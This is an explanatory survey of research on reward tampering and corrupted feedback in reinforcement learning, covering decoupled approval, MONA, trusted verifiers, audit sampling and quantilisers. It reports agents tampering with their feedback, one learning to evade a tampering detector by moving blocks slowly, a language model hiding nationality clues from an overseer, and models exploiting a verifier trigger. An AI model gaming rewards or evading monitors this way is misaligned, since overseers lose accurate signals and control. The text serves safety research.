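Everitt and colleagues also compare possible sources of decoupled feedback. A person could carefully evaluate situations while the agent is in the laboratory, which serves as the safe state. An agent could also learn values from stories, which can describe almost any state. Inferring the reward from a human expert's actions is less reliable, because those actions mainly reveal the value of states a few steps away. In one example, a robot misperceives the human's action in a corrupt state, concludes that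 the human wants to be there, and stays there, incurring maximum regret.

Sometimes an agent gets no reading of a state. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see rewards only through a monitor, such as a person who is sometimes absent. Their algorithm converges to the policy with the best worst case, even if some rewards can never be observed. Designers who know that the shower's sensor is broken could therefore disconnect it, and the robot would plan as if showering were worth as little as possible. But the robot would also avoid a valuable state that had no sensor.

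### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea to actions. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already reflects its long-term consequences, so training ignores later rewards. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, *u*, and asks the supervisor about the other, *k*. Training then changes the policy's parameters θ according to the answer about *k*:

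θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the step size and d̃ is the observed approval. Suppose carrying out *u* may corrupt the feedback by adding an amount c to the true approval d, whatever the question was. The average update is then

E[d ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The expectation of the product factors into two expectations because *c* depends on *u*, which is independent of *k*. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1. The corruption therefore does not change the average update.

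For example, suppose cleaning has an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the reading. An agent that gets feedback on its own action gets readings of 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead takes each action half the time and asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, tampering adds 5 to the average reading for both. Cleaning then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. However, the feedback is much noisier, because each reading is either correct or 10 too high.

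The shower breaks the assumption of a constant addition because its sensor reads 1 whatever the true value is. Decoupling still works there, but less well. If the robot showers a share p of the time, questions about cleaning always get a reading of 1, while questions about showering get a reading of 1 only when the robot is in the shower, so they average p. Cleaning then leads by 1 − p, which is 0.5 if the robot showers half the time but only 0.01 if it showers 99% of the time. It therefore helps to introduce decoupling early.

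Decoupling can fail if an action corrupts only the feedback about itself. Suppose tampering adds 10 to answers about tampering and leaves other answers alone. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average reading for tampering is 10p, compared with 1 for cleaning. Training then favours cleaning if p is below 10% and tampering if it is above. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that weaker guarantees hold if such actions are rare.

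### Tests of decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| training method | episodes with tampering | average true return |
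|---|---|---|
| ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| ordinary rewards, penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| true rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with unalterable rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which is probably the rate of accidents. Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring later rewards. An agent trained this way tampers if it comes across the blocks, but it has no reason to seek them out. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. Each figure is an average of only two runs, though results for these methods varied by less than 3 points between runs.

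The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught every episode in which another agent tampered. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was nearly ideal and consulting it took no human time. Training took about 100 million steps. A person judging one action per second would need more than three years to judge them all, although earlier systems have learned simpler tasks from minutes of human feedback. People may also find it harder to judge an action whose results they never see.

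In later experiments, the source of the approval also mattered. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to the nationality in the rewritten text, but with MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

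Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, an approach they describe as related to decoupled approval. The agent cheated again, writing more positive or more negative summaries depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The agent did not choose the frozen model's actions but could influence them, so the feedback was not really independent of the agent's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

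This protection also keeps an agent trained with MONA from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The agent can still learn to cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

### Using a trusted verifier for some training steps

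If a reliable verifier exists but takes too many resources to use at every step, designers can alternate it with a less demanding one. Egashira and colleagues tested this with the errors they had planted in the arithmetic verifier. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten repaired most of the damage in runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau, so they resembled runs that were merely delayed. But a run that was heading for collapse still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier in every second step.

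With 256 responses per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 trusted verdicts if the trusted verifier is used at one step in ten, and 64,000 if it is used at every second step. Getting that many verdicts costs little when the verifier is a program, but is very expensive when a person has to give them.

In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the cheap verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The cheap verifier then gives every response the same reward, so training steps that use it have no effect, and the model learns only from the trusted steps. Comparing these results with a run of only the 50 or 250 trusted steps would show whether the cheap verifier contributes anything.

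The difference between plateau and collapse fits the earlier experiments with triggers that worked only some of the time. If one step in ten is trusted, a wrong answer with the trigger still gets a reward 90% of the time. If every second step is trusted, it gets one only 50% of the time, and the models in the earlier experiments ignored "python" altogether when it worked that often. A correct answer earns more in both cases, but a model that is still weak at arithmetic can produce the trigger much more easily, so it may adopt the trigger before it learns to answer correctly.

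Because the trigger survives, designers cannot expect further progress if they return to the cheap verifier alone. They also need to check that the trigger is harmless. An opening such as "Certainly" is harmless, but a trusted verifier that examines only the final answer would leave a harmful trigger in place too.

### How many trusted labels an audit needs

Designers can also use trusted labels to find faults instead of training on them. The labels must come from the current policy's outputs, since older ones go out of date. If a fault appears in a share f of the outputs, a random sample of n outputs misses it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one example, n must be about 3/f:

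| share of outputs with the fault | trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking only rewarded outputs reduces the number of labels needed to find false positives. If the verifier rewards half of all outputs, a false positive that appears in 1% of all outputs appears in 2% of the rewarded ones, and 149 labels are enough for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

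Frequent small audits can be much more likely to catch a growing fault than one large audit at the start. Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of outputs at first, and its frequency doubles every ten steps as training reinforces it. Checking 300 outputs at the start has a 26% chance of finding it. Six audits of 50 outputs, ten steps apart, use the same number of labels but have a 96% chance of finding it by the time it reaches 3.2% of outputs. That leaves time to repair the verifier before the fault spreads to most outputs.

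These numbers apply only if one example is enough to recognise the fault. If the verifier also makes many random errors, a single wrong reward is not enough to identify the fault, and designers need the much larger samples required to compare groups of outputs.

Proving that errors are rare costs more than finding one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, use trusted labels to certify a rule that decides which updates to apply. The rule accepts an update if the verifier's signals look reliable, consults a second verifier if they are borderline, and otherwise skips the update. Designers fix a set of candidate rules before they see any trusted labels. With n labels, G candidate rules and a permitted failure probability of δ, each estimate has a margin of error of

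√(log(3G/δ) / (2n))

On GSM8K, a small Qwen model reached 74.1% accuracy with this method. The rule applied 41% of the updates, and 6.97% of those pushed the model in the wrong direction, below the limit of 8%. Choosing the same number of updates at random raised the share of harmful ones by 2.6 percentage points. Verification took 1.16 times as many resources as it did without the method.

The certificate requires many more trusted labels when the error rate is close to the limit. If the trusted labels showed exactly these rates, a single candidate rule and δ = 0.05 would require about 113,000 labels. If they showed no harmful updates at all, 1,880 would be enough. Changing the policy or the verifier also requires a new certificate with fresh labels. Since every training step changes the policy, designers in practice have to accept a certificate that is slightly out of date.

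Feeding audit results back into the reward is also risky, because if the detector misses some faults, the agent learns to produce those, as it did with the tampering penalty. Uesato and colleagues suggest instead using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, which gives the agent no training signal for evading it.

### Choosing at random among good options

When no trusted feedback is available, designers can make the agent less selective. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-scoring share f of a trusted policy's actions. No action is then more than 1/f times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the coverage ratio is at most 1/f. With f = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the trusted policy's.

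If the trusted policy ends up in the shower in 0.1% of runs, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 does so in at most 1% of runs. With f = 0.001, it might do so in every run. The designers must therefore set f well above the frequency of the fault, which they may not know.

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupted rewards, and their version doesn't need a trusted policy. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that at most q of the S states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. They also assume that good states are plentiful, meaning that for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more.

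The agent then chooses from at least (1 − δ)S states. At most q of these are corrupt, and the others have a true reward of at least δ, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)S))

This is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/S), which limits the average regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/S))². If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, δ is 0.968, the agent picks from about 32 states, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under similar conditions, the two idealised agents that look for the single best state could have a regret close to 1. If 10% of states are corrupt, the quantiliser's bound rises to 0.53.

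The bound is an average over the random choice. A robot that picks the shower stays there permanently, so about one robot in 32 could lose everything while the others do well.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 cells. Goal cells have a reward of 0.9, most other cells have 0.1, and one corrupt cell shows 1 but is worth 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps:

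| agent | one goal cell | two goal cells | four goal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Softmax also chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher values, but it does not help much. If many actions lead to the corrupt state, most of its choices end there. The quantiliser chooses randomly among states instead, so the number of routes to the corrupt state does not matter.

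The quantiliser's advantage is clear with two or four goals. With one goal, the results do not match the theory. All three thresholds select the same two cells, the goal and the corrupt one, so the true reward should be about 0.45 in each case. At δ = 0.8 it was 0.049, so only about one run in 20 settled on the goal. Some detail of the implementation must have favoured the corrupt cell. The grid also has too few good cells to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the results illustrate the idea but do not test the bound.

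Few real tasks let an agent earn its reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among policies. It gives more weight to policies that collect reward from many different states, because if it picked evenly from all high-scoring policies, many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. It must first estimate the value of every policy, and a grid of 25 cells with five actions already has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as purely theoretical. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

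*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested a practical form of quantilization that imitates the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On three simulated tasks with misleading scores, this method did better than agents that maximised the score. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, it did clearly better on one task and somewhat worse on the other two. Taylor's guarantee requires that the score never underrate an action by more than a fixed amount. Only one task met this condition, and it was not the one where the method did best.

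More recent assessments are also cautious. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer form of best-of-n sampling on models that control robots. The robot draws one of 75 candidate actions at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This improved results only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, argues that the benefits of limited optimisation are unlikely to outweigh its drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is correct.
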